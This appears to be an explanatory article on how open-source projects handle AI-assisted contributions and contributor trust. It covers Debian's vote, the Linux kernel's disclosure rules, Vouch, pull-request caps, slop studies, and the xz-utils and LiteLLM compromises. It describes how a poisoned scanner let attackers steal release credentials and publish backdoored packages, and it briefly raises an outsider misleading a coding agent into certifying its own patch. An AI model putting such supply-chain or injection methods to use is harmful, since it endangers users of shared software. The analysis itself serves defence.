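A rebuild can show that a package matches its source code, but someone still has to decide whether the source is good, and AI now writes a lot of it. Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* in November that much of the latest test version of the Linux kernel came from AI fixes. He planned to stop mentioning this because people could now take it for granted.

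Many developers think the tool doesn't matter as long as a person understands the change and takes responsibility for it. Others want their projects to refuse AI output because it wears out reviewers, has an unclear legal status and stops newcomers from learning the work. Debian's developers voted on the question in August 2026, with eight proposals on the ballot.

### From a ban to "responsible use"

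Proposal A, by Matthias Geiger, was the strictest proposal. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), it would have added a rule to the project's Social Contract against direct contributions written with any help from a large language model (LLM). The rule would have covered packaging, documentation, translations and Debian's own software. Geiger took some ideas and wording from other projects, including Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose council banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024.

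Proposal G, a narrower ban, would have kept AI output out of Debian but let contributors use AI for research and analysis. If the hypothetical harness had such a rule, the newcomer could ask a chatbot why the scorer marks "1,250" wrong, but would have to write the fix themselves.

Proposal C asked contributors to avoid LLMs but did not ban AI-written code, because many of the outside projects that Debian packages already use LLMs. It would still have required people to write their own messages to others, disclose any use of LLMs for Debian work and respect a maintainer's decision to refuse AI contributions. Breaking these rules would have led to disciplinary action, which no other proposal mentioned.

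Proposal F also encouraged people to avoid AI where practical, but it treated disclosure as a courtesy. Levsen, who presented Debian's rebuilding service, proposed H, which discouraged LLMs mainly because of climate damage.

B and D would have accepted AI-assisted work on conditions. Under B, contributors should check the AI tool's terms, check that they have the right to submit any third-party code in its output, understand the change, and disclose substantial AI help. Lucas Nussbaum, who proposed B, had posted an early draft in February as *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Nussbaum disclosed that AI tools had helped improve it and that one had suggested the seventh point.

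D had similar conditions and also required people to add any sign-offs and cryptographic signatures themselves, so an AI agent could have prepared a package but not signed it.

Proposal E, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", by Marc Haber, won. Debian now neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools, and holds every contribution to the same standards. Contributors should understand, review and test AI output, and change it where necessary. Debian encourages but doesn't require them to disclose AI help.

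E is stricter about large automated changes. Anyone planning to file bugs in bulk or send patches for many packages should first seek the project's agreement. A human should oversee the process and remain accountable for what it does. Contributors must also keep cryptographic keys, credentials and unpublished security reports away from outside AI services unless explicitly permitted to share them.

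### The result

According to the count published by Debian (2026), 425 of the 1,045 developers voted, a turnout of about 41%. They ranked the eight proposals and "none of the above" in order of preference, with ties allowed. Debian then compared the options two at a time. Option E won because more voters ranked it above each other option than below it.

| Proposal | AI-assisted work | Disclosure | Votes for it and for "none of the above" | Votes for E and for this proposal |
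|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Not covered | 144–257 | 287–115 |
| B | Allow on conditions | Expected for substantial help | 267–139 | 203–148 |
| C | Discourage, with some firm rules | Required | 176–230 | 272–127 |
| D | Allow on conditions | Expected | 259–146 | 232–115 |
| E | Allow under the usual standards | Encouraged | 281–126 | – |
| F | Discourage | Encouraged | 276–133 | 210–130 |
| G | Ban AI output, allow AI for research | Not covered | 213–192 | 251–139 |
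| H | Discourage | Welcomed | 225–176 | 244–154 |

A needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, but it fell well short of even a simple majority. A small majority preferred G's ban on AI output to "none of the above", although many more voters preferred E to G.

The vote is a poor guide to what developers think about disclosure. E beat B by 55 votes, with 74 voters expressing no preference between them, but B also had extra licensing conditions. B beat "none of the above" by almost two to one, so most voters would probably have accepted a stronger disclosure rule.

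In mailing-list comments collected in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, Haber regretted that Debian would lose contributors, as it would have whichever side won, and suggested revisiting the result in about two years. Another commenter wanted Debian to accommodate "the very large minority" who would have preferred to ban or discourage AI.

### Tired reviewers and untrained newcomers

The argument about reviewers is partly one of fairness, since a contributor can spend a minute generating a patch that takes someone else an hour to check. Gard Spreemann, who proposed G, argued that the people doing this extra work are often not the ones using the AI, and that the imbalance would erode trust between members.

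Geiger complained more specifically that Debian's packaging methods have changed over the years, so a model tends to mix old practices with new ones and may invent copyright details. An experienced packager might still get something useful from the result, but a newcomer wouldn't know how to fix it.

Supporters of E can reply that blindly submitting AI output already breaks the rules. But a reviewer often has to read a patch to discover that the submitter didn't read it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that Debian added no new check and relies on human review, which tends to suffer as the volume of code grows. The article cites an analysis by the company OX Security of more than 300 repositories, 50 of which used AI coding tools. OX Security found that AI-written code was no worse per line than human-written code, and that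 the problem was its volume. If that is generally true, Geiger's point about quality is weaker than Spreemann's about workload.

The Linux kernel's developers try to reduce maintainers' workload by giving instructions directly to AI assistants. As of 5 November 2026, *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, requires an assistant that finds a nontrivial bug to try to reproduce it, then write and test a fix. The assistant must state anything it could not test, and it must never send a report or patch itself. The developers explain that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. An assistant that follows the instructions does some of the checking a maintainer would otherwise do, but an operator can leave the instructions out.

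Geiger also argued that newcomers who depend on LLMs don't learn how Debian works, and so can't replace a developer who burns out. Geiger gave sources for the claims about AI's accuracy but not for this one. A project without trained successors has fewer people to choose from when it needs help, as Collin found at xz-utils. Haber's text is more hopeful and suggests that volunteers who save time with AI can spend more of it on review and collaboration.

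In the comma example, much of the learning happens after the newcomer opens the pull request, when the maintainer asks about "3,5". Someone who wrote the line by hand could have missed that problem too. If AI wrote the line, the newcomer can still learn from the question by working out the answer themselves. If they paste the question into a chatbot and send back its answer, they learn nothing from the time the maintainer spent.

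### Who owns AI-written code

Nobody can yet say with confidence who owns code a model writes, or whether the licences on its training data still apply to the output. Debian refuses human work with an unclear copyright or licence, and Geiger saw no reason to make an exception for AI. E tells contributors to avoid material whose legal status they can't reasonably justify, but takes no position on the law itself.

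It is difficult for a volunteer to vouch for the origin of AI-generated code. Help Net Security notes that a model can reproduce part of a licensed program without any sign that it has done so. A contributor can understand every line and still not know where it came from. Making contributors responsible for the code's origin mostly settles whom to blame if something goes wrong.

A ban may also serve to assign blame. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a set of programs that turn source code into software a computer can run, declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output, according to a policy quoted by a Slashdot reader. Another reader defended the policy on grounds of liability, arguing that if GCC later had to remove AI-written code, whoever had broken the rule would be at fault. A court might disagree. The policy also has a different aim from Debian's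 Proposal A, which would have banned even an AI-written one-line comma fix. GCC's policy would allow that fix if it were too small to be legally significant, as it probably would be.

The legal risk also depends on what a project makes. Debian writes only a small part of the software it distributes and could drop a package that ran into legal trouble. GCC could not easily drop a large part of its own compiler. The maintainers of an evaluation harness could delete one doubtful test, but they would need much longer to replace the code that runs and scores all the tests.

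### Can a project enforce a ban?

Geiger admitted that enforcement could be difficult. Proposal A called its ban a statement of intent and relied on Debian's members to follow it in good faith.

Kernel developers have had the same problem with much milder rules. In July 2026, Vlastimil Babka wrote that they couldn't enforce a requirement to label AI-assisted patches. According to Babka, even if a submission shows many signs of AI, there is no definite proof if the submitter denies using it. Babka thought this had probably already happened in the kernel's memory management subsystem.

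An unenforceable ban on AI work hurts honest contributors most. If two newcomers submit the same carefully checked, AI-written comma fix, maintainers will reject it only from the one who mentions the AI. A rule that allows AI work but lets maintainers reject it has a weaker form of the same problem, because disclosure can still count against the contributor.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, thought a project should state its expectations even if some people ignore them. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Torvalds reacted by refusing to make "stupid rules" against using particular tools. He sarcastically suggested banning compilers so that developers would have to prove they understood what their programs do.

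Pinchart has the stronger argument about enforcement. Projects have many rules they can't enforce, including the rule that contributors must have the right to submit their code, and most people probably follow them anyway. A written rule also gives a maintainer grounds to stop working with somebody who lied. The comparison with compilers is also weak, because reviewers read the code a person wrote rather than the compiler's output, but they have to read the code a model writes. Torvalds is right, though, that a ban on the tool doesn't measure competence, since people can write bad code by hand.

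### How the kernel changed its mind about labels

Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to kernel patches to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the work. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents from adding it. The human submitter must review all the AI-written code, check the licensing, sign off personally and take full responsibility.

The rules on labelling have changed more often. At the 2025 Maintainers Summit, kernel developers wanted human accountability for every patch, disclosure of AI tools and no purely machine-generated submissions, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The developer Sasha Levin promised to document these rules but did not commit to enforcing them. The resulting policy, released with Linux 7.0, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag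 naming the AI tool and model.

Jonathan Corbet, who helps maintain the documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the patches made with help from a particular model if a court ruled against its maker over copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet couldn't say whether either use would prove valuable.

Others disliked giving AI companies free advertising. In July, Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants* (2026) shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Ts'o supported leaving out the model's name because some developers might be using unreleased products. The tag could then no longer serve the two uses Corbet had described, because both depended on knowing which model had helped.

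Jeff Layton went further in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) and proposed dropping the tag, because many people didn't use it and nobody had a clear purpose for the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman objected, wanting to know when someone had used an LLM in order to review the patch accordingly, and said "that's on them" if people lied about it.

By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing the tag. Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits counted for Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac. Some contributors had never heard of the rule and others deliberately ignored it. Maintainers agreed at their October summit to drop the requirement, and it was gone from the documentation by 5 November.

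Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to disclose which tools they used, which parts of the work the tools produced and how they tested the result. If a short series of prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include the prompts. The summit preferred to have these details in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026).

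### Does disclosure help a reviewer?

Labelling AI-assisted patches helps, but a patch without a label may still have involved AI. If AI helped with 40 of every 100 patches and contributors labelled only 10 of those 40, then 30 of the 90 unlabelled patches would have involved AI. A reviewer who read only the labelled patches closely would miss three-quarters of the AI-assisted work.

A description of what the AI did is more useful than a yes or no, because an AI-translated commit message needs a different check from an AI-written scoring function. Jori Koolstra made this argument in July and suggested putting the information in the cover letter, and the maintainers decided on much the same approach three months later. Another participant in the July discussions thought a standard tag was clearer and easier. Tags are easier for a program to count, but a count is of little use to a reviewer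 judging a single patch.

Kernel maintainers may treat a patch labeled as AI-assisted like any other, ask for extra tests, give it a lower priority or reject it outright. If the submitter can't explain the work, the maintainer may refuse it without a detailed review, which probably saves more time than the label does.

A drawback of moving disclosure to the cover letter is that the information no longer stays with the code. LPAR complains that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI was to blame. The blog also argues that hiding which parts are AI-written will make the kernel's licence impossible to enforce in the United States, where AI output cannot have copyright. That claim is too strong, because the US Copyright Office lets people claim their own contributions to a mixed work, and people wrote a great deal of the kernel before these tools existed. The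 objection is stronger for new files written mostly by AI, where the only record of who wrote what may be an old email.

### When the responsible person leaves

Taking responsibility for a change means being able to explain it before it is merged. A maintainer can test this with any contributor, even a pseudonymous one, which is one reason Inspect Evals wants contributors to answer human reviewers themselves. After the merge, it also means fixing any mistakes, and perhaps facing consequences if they were serious. But a volunteer with a pseudonymous account can just stop replying. The maintainer who accepted the comma fix then has to look after it, even if the policy holds the submitter responsible.

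This is less of a problem at Debian, where the established member who uploads a newcomer's package risks their own reputation. Maintainers usually add their own sign-offs to kernel patches before the code reaches Torvalds. A small safety project may have only the newcomer and one busy maintainer, so its rule about responsibility depends almost entirely on the maintainer.

The account responsible for the bad xz-utils releases was never in doubt, but that made very little difference because nobody could find its owner.

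An AI agent can't be responsible in this sense, so the rules always hold a person responsible. With large automated changes, that person may not have read every patch. Debian's requirement to discuss such changes beforehand helps because other developers can object to the plan before hundreds of patches arrive.

### Sabotage by someone who follows the rules

None of Debian's eight proposals deals with deliberate sabotage. The developers were arguing about quality, copyright and AI's effects on their community, and Proposal E is a reasonable answer to some of those worries. But copying it would do little to protect a safety project from an attacker.

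Jia Tan could easily have met E's requirement that contributors understand and test their work. A ban on AI wouldn't have helped either, since an attacker can write the code by hand or lie about using AI.

The rules may still help indirectly. If they reduce careless submissions, reviewers have more time for the rest and might notice something odd. Requiring a human to sign off prevents an agent misled by an outsider from certifying its own patch, provided the human reads the patch. Debian's rule about keys and credentials also makes contributors less likely to leak those needed to publish a release.

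When the kernel project stopped asking contributors to name the model they used, it gave up a permanent record that might have been useful if honest contributors had used an unsafe model. If researchers found that someone had tampered with a coding model, truthful labels could have helped the project find the affected code.

Even if everyone had followed it, a ban would have covered only part of what Debian distributes, because Proposals A and G both exempted software from outside projects, including the Linux kernel and its many AI-assisted fixes. The maintainers of a harness with a similar ban could require a person to write the comma fix by hand, but the harness would still run on dependencies whose maintainers make their own rules about AI.

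## The case for limiting who may submit

Even with rules about AI-written code, maintainers have to read whatever people submit. Some would rather limit who may submit, or how much, so that they have less to review.

Supporters of limits argue that open source used to have one without anyone planning it. An outsider who wanted to change a program had to learn how it worked, write the change and follow the project's procedures. Mitchell Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh in *Vouch* (2026), recalls that for more than 20 years this work kept out many poor contributions. People can now use AI to produce a plausible change to a program they hardly understand, so a maintainer learns little from receiving one.

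Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, thinks the effort that contributing used to take was evidence of commitment. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) explains that anyone who had learned enough to open a pull request had shown that they cared about the project, so the maintainers owed them a proper review. Lamb could not keep that up once there were too many pull requests to review in the time available.

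This argument applies even if AI-written code is good, because a maintainer with ten hours a week cannot review fifteen hours' worth of patches. Regular contributors have to wait in the same queue. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb admitted to often taking weeks to reply to existing community members, partly because of the stream of new pull requests.

### Vouching and denouncing

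Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026 and first used it for Ghostty, a terminal program he maintains in his free time. A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of usernames, one per line. A minus sign before a username means the project has denounced that person, and it has vouched for everyone else on the list. People who are not on the list are unknown.

When somebody opens a pull request, an automated job looks up their name in a list and can close the request if nobody has vouched for them. The job lets through bots and collaborators who have write access. A project can choose a looser setting that stops only denounced people. Maintainers update the list by writing "vouch" or "denounce" in a comment.

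A newcomer to Ghostty first opens a discussion explaining what they want to change and why. They have to keep it short and write it without AI, though they may use AI for the code if they understand the result. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer can open pull requests. People who had contributed before Ghostty adopted Vouch have to go through the same process. Anyone who repeatedly breaks the rules or sends poor work goes on a public list of denounced users, and bots close everything they submit.

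Other projects can set a higher or lower bar. Hashimoto's is low. He vouches for people who introduce themselves and describe how they would like to help, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. A newcomer he vouches for cannot vouch for others or merge anything.

This kind of vouch is much weaker than a signature in the kernel's web of trust, because the maintainer may know the newcomer only from a few sentences. But it restores a little of the old effort and requires it before the maintainer has any code to read.

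### A cap on open pull requests

GitHub (2026) added a different control in June, which lets maintainers limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository at once. Someone who reaches the limit can't open another until one of theirs is closed or merged. Draft pull requests don't count towards the limit. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any other permissions. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

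When an AI agent opens a pull request for someone, GitHub counts it towards that person's limit. GitHub hopes that contributors will choose their best work if they can submit only a few pull requests at a time. Its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three pleased maintainers, one of whom said the cap had made them want to review again, but gives no figures on whether queues became shorter. It reports that developers now merge over 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. That count includes only pull requests that projects accepted, so the increase doesn't show how much junk maintainers receive.

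GitHub acknowledges that the cap doesn't stop someone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred repositories, and it is looking for ways to catch this. It also plans to exempt contributors from the limit automatically if, for example, they have an older account or the project has merged their work before.

The game engine Godot (2026) requires newcomers, meaning anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests, to get a maintainer's permission before adding a feature or reorganising a lot of code, but they can still fix bugs and improve documentation. The approved-contributors rule at Inspect Evals is stricter than any of these.

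### What maintainers flagged as slop

Maintainers call low-quality AI-generated submissions "slop", and many use the word as a label on GitHub. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) measured the problem by searching 10,000 popular, well-established repositories for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label. After discarding 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, all opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

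The monthly number of flagged pull requests rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then stayed at about that level for two months. Some of the increase may have come from the word used to flag them becoming more popular. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and two of them, Hugging Face's transformers and a Python tool called click, accounted for about 42% of the total.

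Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%. The median time to close the others was about six hours, and the mean was 3.25 days. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. About 4% protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their work.

The researchers also read the comments to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. The table lists the most common reasons, plus suspected malice. Some pull requests had more than one reason.

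| Maintainers' reason | All repositories | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, nothing further | 117 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
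| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Possibly malicious | 3 | 2 |

Only 439 of the pull requests, about a quarter, were closed or flagged without a reason, though Raskin and colleagues write in the paper's summary that most were. Of those 439, 339 came from the two largest repositories. The researchers suspect that maintainers were too tired to explain, but the maintainers may also have had a policy of not replying.

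The study includes only pull requests that maintainers called slop, so its 0.6% merge rate doesn't measure how often AI-assisted work is good enough to merge. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-assisted pull requests, merges 60, rejects 30 for ordinary reasons and labels 10 as slop. The study would count only those 10 and record a merge rate of zero. The 0.6% shows only that maintainers rarely merge work they have called slop, as one would expect. The sample may also include clumsy work that people wrote by hand, and it leaves out any slop that maintainers closed without using the word.

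The study is more useful for judging which limits might work. The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had opened only one, so a cap of three open pull requests per account would not have stopped them. Quick rejection also weakens a cap, because closing a pull request frees its author to open another. Requiring every pull request to address a reported problem would not have helped much either, since two-thirds of the flagged ones already linked to one.

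Size is a poor filter too. The median flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a large sample from before AI coding tools, when projects merged about 85% of pull requests. If most of the flagged work came from people the projects didn't know, a vouching rule would probably have stopped more of it than any of these filters.

### A survey and a growing queue

In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, published in October 2026, respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, as Zorz reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). Maintainers of these large projects worried more about burnout than about code quality.

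"Low quality or AI-generated" combines two different things, so it would include a careful, AI-written kernel fix, although Torvalds accepts plenty of those. The headline of Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* labels the whole quarter "AI slop". The figure is also an average of people's impressions, not a count of pull requests. Slop is still likely more common than Raskin and colleagues' 76 repositories might suggest, because most projects probably don't label it.

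Only 35% of projects in the survey had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and about one in ten banned them (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). Where there were no rules, maintainers mostly read the code themselves or trusted people they knew, and about a quarter had no check at all. Three in four used AI tools to help review contributions. Six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. This is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' estimates, unless the careless contributors send far more pull requests or didn't answer the survey.

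Lamb gives counts, though for only one project, DataFusion. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in less than three hours. Some accounts had submitted more than 500, and Lamb doubted that anyone could have paid much attention to so many.

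The automated tests were also overloaded, and on some days that autumn they took more than seven hours to start. DataFusion now runs them in contributors' own copies of the repository, using the contributors' allowance of computing time, and the wait is back to minutes.

DataFusion also limited people without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts. Maintainers now ask agents to submit only under meaningful human supervision, and they are quicker to close pull requests from prolific authors who don't answer comments or reply with unedited AI output. On 1 December, Lamb reported that the number of open pull requests was still rising. It might have risen faster without the limit, but we can't tell from one project that made several changes at about the same time.

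Slower, stricter review seems to have improved some of the code. After Lamb and others asked for changes, one contribution shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 that people could easily check. But this took several rounds of a maintainer's attention, which DataFusion is short of.

### Where AI-assisted patches are welcome

Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience with SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. He wrote in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the code patched symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, AI fixes have become roughly right, and people who used to send only a bug report now send a detailed fix as well.

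De Icaza starts by having two AI models review each patch, rather than reading it line by line. They often find design faults that would take him hours to trace. He then passes the findings to the contributor, or finishes the work himself if the contributor has disappeared. He pays for the models, which some volunteers can't afford.

Security reports to the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, also improved. In 2025, its leader, Daniel Stenberg, described the project as overwhelmed by AI slop in these reports. By April 2026, he said the slop had stopped and very good reports were arriving, nearly all of them made with AI's help. Curl had also stopped paying rewards for reports, so better AI may not be the only explanation.

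The two maintainers' projects get pull requests from different kinds of people. De Icaza assumes that everyone who submits one ran into a problem while using SwiftTerm. Lamb found that many of DataFusion's came from people with no apparent connection to the project, and he now gives priority to users because they can tell whether a change is useful. If de Icaza started getting 12 pull requests in three hours from one stranger, he might well want a cap too. He accepts that his approach is hard to scale when a few maintainers already have too much to do, and he sympathises with Godot's maintainers, who have far more to review.

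His complaint about Godot concerns a different rule, its ban on using AI to write substantial pieces of code. He offered Godot a small bug fix that his team had already tested in its own version, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected the fix under that ban. His team has made 60 to 80 improvements to its version, and he warns that such policies lead people to keep good fixes to themselves. Godot's limit on newcomers would have allowed a small bug fix, and Ghostty allows AI-written code from people it has vouched for. His case is therefore a better argument against banning AI-written code than against limiting what newcomers may submit.

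### Looking for bad faith in a contributor's record

A project that limits submissions from strangers must decide when a contributor is no longer a stranger, and projects usually judge this by the person's record. Jia Tan's record was excellent, and researchers have since searched it for signs that could have warned Collin.

In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) collected public GitHub data on xz-utils and 19 other projects that systemd directly or indirectly depends on. She first searched for people who had merged their own pull requests without review fairly soon after joining a project. Of 1,996 people who had written a pull request, 40 had merged at least one of their own without review. After she excluded long-standing contributors and a few odd cases, four remained.

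One of the four was Jia Tan. Another had become the main maintainer of a project after meeting the previous maintainer in person. The third had contributed for years under an email address that wasn't linked to their current account. The fourth had an email address at the same company as the project's maintainer.

Nealon's second search looked for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Jia Tan wrote 17.4% of the commits to xz-utils while active for 12.5% of its history. This search also returned four people, and the three besides Jia Tan were again legitimate maintainers or contributors. One of those three had also appeared in the first search, so the two searches wrongly flagged five people in total.

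Nealon considers both searches promising, and the lists were short enough for one person to check. Jia Tan first merged an unreviewed pull request in December 2022, so the first search could in principle have flagged him 14 months before the backdoor. But he was the only known attacker in the data, and Nealon had based the searches on published descriptions of what he did, so Nealon was likely to find him. The searches have not yet found a previously unknown attacker.

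False alarms would also be a problem in larger searches. The first search wrongly picked out three of 1,996 people, or 0.15%. At that rate, a search of 100,000 contributors would pick out about 150 innocent people. If the 100,000 included one attacker and the search found them, each person picked out would still have less than a 1% chance of being the attacker. Nealon warns against presuming malice, because people have good reasons to use an alias or have little presence elsewhere online.

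In their study of writing styles, Welsh and colleagues also looked at other possible warning signs. Jia Tan changed an average of about 132 lines each time he edited a file, compared with 47 for Collin. Jia Tan's influence on the code, measured by who had worked on which files, peaked around the times of the malicious changes. The final malicious commits also came at unusual hours, but so had some harmless ones.

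The detailed comparison of changes was mostly with one other person, and two honest developers can easily differ that much, since someone adding tests or translations will tend to change more lines than someone adjusting old code. Like Nealon, Welsh and colleagues had one real attacker to learn from. They present the signs as a reason for further research, and they have no false-alarm rate because they didn't try the method on other projects.

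In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored projects instead of people. For 66 important Debian packages, they looked at such things as how often projects merged changes without review and how much work people had done before gaining more authority. They distrust reputation scores for individuals because the xz-utils case showed that someone can manipulate a reputation. A poor project score is also easier to act on fairly, since maintainers can require a second reviewer without accusing anybody.

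*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) describes a private meeting that the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a US research group, held in March 2025 for 18 practitioners from 17 companies. They agreed that it is hard to distinguish a malicious change from an honest mistake, because both can cause the same fault. One participant thought that it is hard to judge intent from a single commit and easier from a person's whole history. Several preferred to treat every commit as possibly malicious.

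At a meeting in July 2025, 12 people from six US government agencies had much the same difficulty. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) concluded that there had been no significant progress on identifying intent or finding reliable signals. Some participants argued for partial trust, in which a project's visible history and reputation make up for not knowing who its developers are. Jia Tan's history is a difficult case for that view because most of it was useful work.

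### Newcomers who can't get in

Lamb now gives priority to work from users and earlier contributors, and to changes that other contributors have approved. He also favours people whose accounts are more than a year old and who have a reasonable history elsewhere. He admits that newcomers need reviews to build the record that would help them get reviewed. He is confident that motivated people will find a way, and some surely will, but nobody hears from those who give up.

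How much a limit hurts an honest newcomer depends on its design. The person with the one-line comma fix would not notice DataFusion's cap, and Godot's limit on newcomers would still let them send a bug fix. Ghostty's maintainers would first ask them for an introduction of a few sentences, which is a small request unless they are shy or write English badly. The maintainers don't want AI to write it, whereas Godot allows machine translation of text that a person wrote.

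At Inspect Evals, the newcomer could only report the bug and upload a log, but that would give the maintainers some of the evidence of real use that Lamb looks for. If Inspect Evals counted good reports towards approval, people could earn it without submitting more code for review.

Godot's maintainers also worry about their own future. They say reviewing is rewarding partly because it teaches someone who may later become a reviewer, and they chose their limit with that in mind. In the Linux Foundation's survey, most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to join, but more thought new contributors now needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less.

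### Copying another project's judgement

A project can set Vouch to read other projects' lists, so that someone trusted by one project is trusted by another. It can copy denouncements too. This saves newcomers and maintainers work, but a mistake can spread to projects whose maintainers have never seen the person's work.

Suppose a harness's maintainer wrongly denounces a newcomer because their comma fix "looks AI". Three other projects copy the harness's list and block the newcomer. A fifth project may mistake the four denouncements for four separate opinions, although only one person looked at the fix. Maintainers do make such judgements on thin evidence. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, the only stated fault of 117 pull requests was that they looked AI-generated.

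Approvals can go wrong in the same way, because a vouch means different things in different projects. At Ghostty, it may mean only that someone introduced themselves politely. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by a developer called rosslazer, describes collecting the lists from across GitHub and giving each user a score, with more weight for vouches from popular repositories. The next step was to let projects use that score to approve contributors automatically. A popular project doesn't necessarily check people more carefully, and the score would hide how little some of the original vouches meant.

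A project would be safer if it treated other projects' lists as a reason to review someone, and recorded who made each decision and why. Vouch has room for a written reason beside a name. Somebody also has to be able to correct an entry, and every project that copied it would need to receive the correction.

### People who are already inside

None of these limits applies to people a project already trusts. Vouch's check and GitHub's cap both skip anyone with write access. Jia Tan could have passed Ghostty's test with an introduction and a harmless patch, and would have been exempt once he became a maintainer.

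Hashimoto meant the limits to keep out low-effort submissions, not to stop an attack like that. Lamb believes that most people who send such submissions mean well, and maintainers suspected malice in only three of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied. This suggests that limits on newcomers mainly save time, though it doesn't show that attacks are rare, because a well-disguised one would not look like slop.

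## Do attacks come through newcomers or through what is already trusted?

Limits on newcomers protect a project only from attackers who arrive as newcomers, not from those who steal a maintainer's credentials or tamper with a tool the project already uses. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library many AI tools depend on, and of the guardrail library Guardrails AI, without either project accepting a malicious change from a newcomer.

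### The scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, and can apply guardrails to the requests. A machine running LiteLLM often holds API keys for several of those companies, so it is a good target for a thief.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. On 19 March 2026, attackers used one of Aqua's service accounts, which are meant for automated jobs, to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they also took over 75 of the 76 version labels on the ready-made step that many projects use to run Trivy. A pipeline that used one of those labels could get the malicious code.

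LiteLLM had not pinned the version of the Trivy scanner it used. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes two other weaknesses. All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, and LiteLLM kept its long-lived release credentials there, so the scanner could read them even though it did not need them.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. They did not change the code in its repository.

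Sources disagree about how long people could install these versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installs. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because its staff handled the quarantine and published the time each stage took. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they may be affected.

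People and automated jobs downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. At its usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would have had roughly 258,000 installs across all versions while the malicious ones were available, so nearly half fetched whatever version was newest.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the malware because it had a bug. His computer ran out of memory and stopped responding soon after he installed the package, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Like Freund with xz-utils, McMahon noticed a side effect of the attack. He then used Claude to confirm that the copy on PyPI was malicious, and Claude suggested where to report it (Willison, 2026). PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

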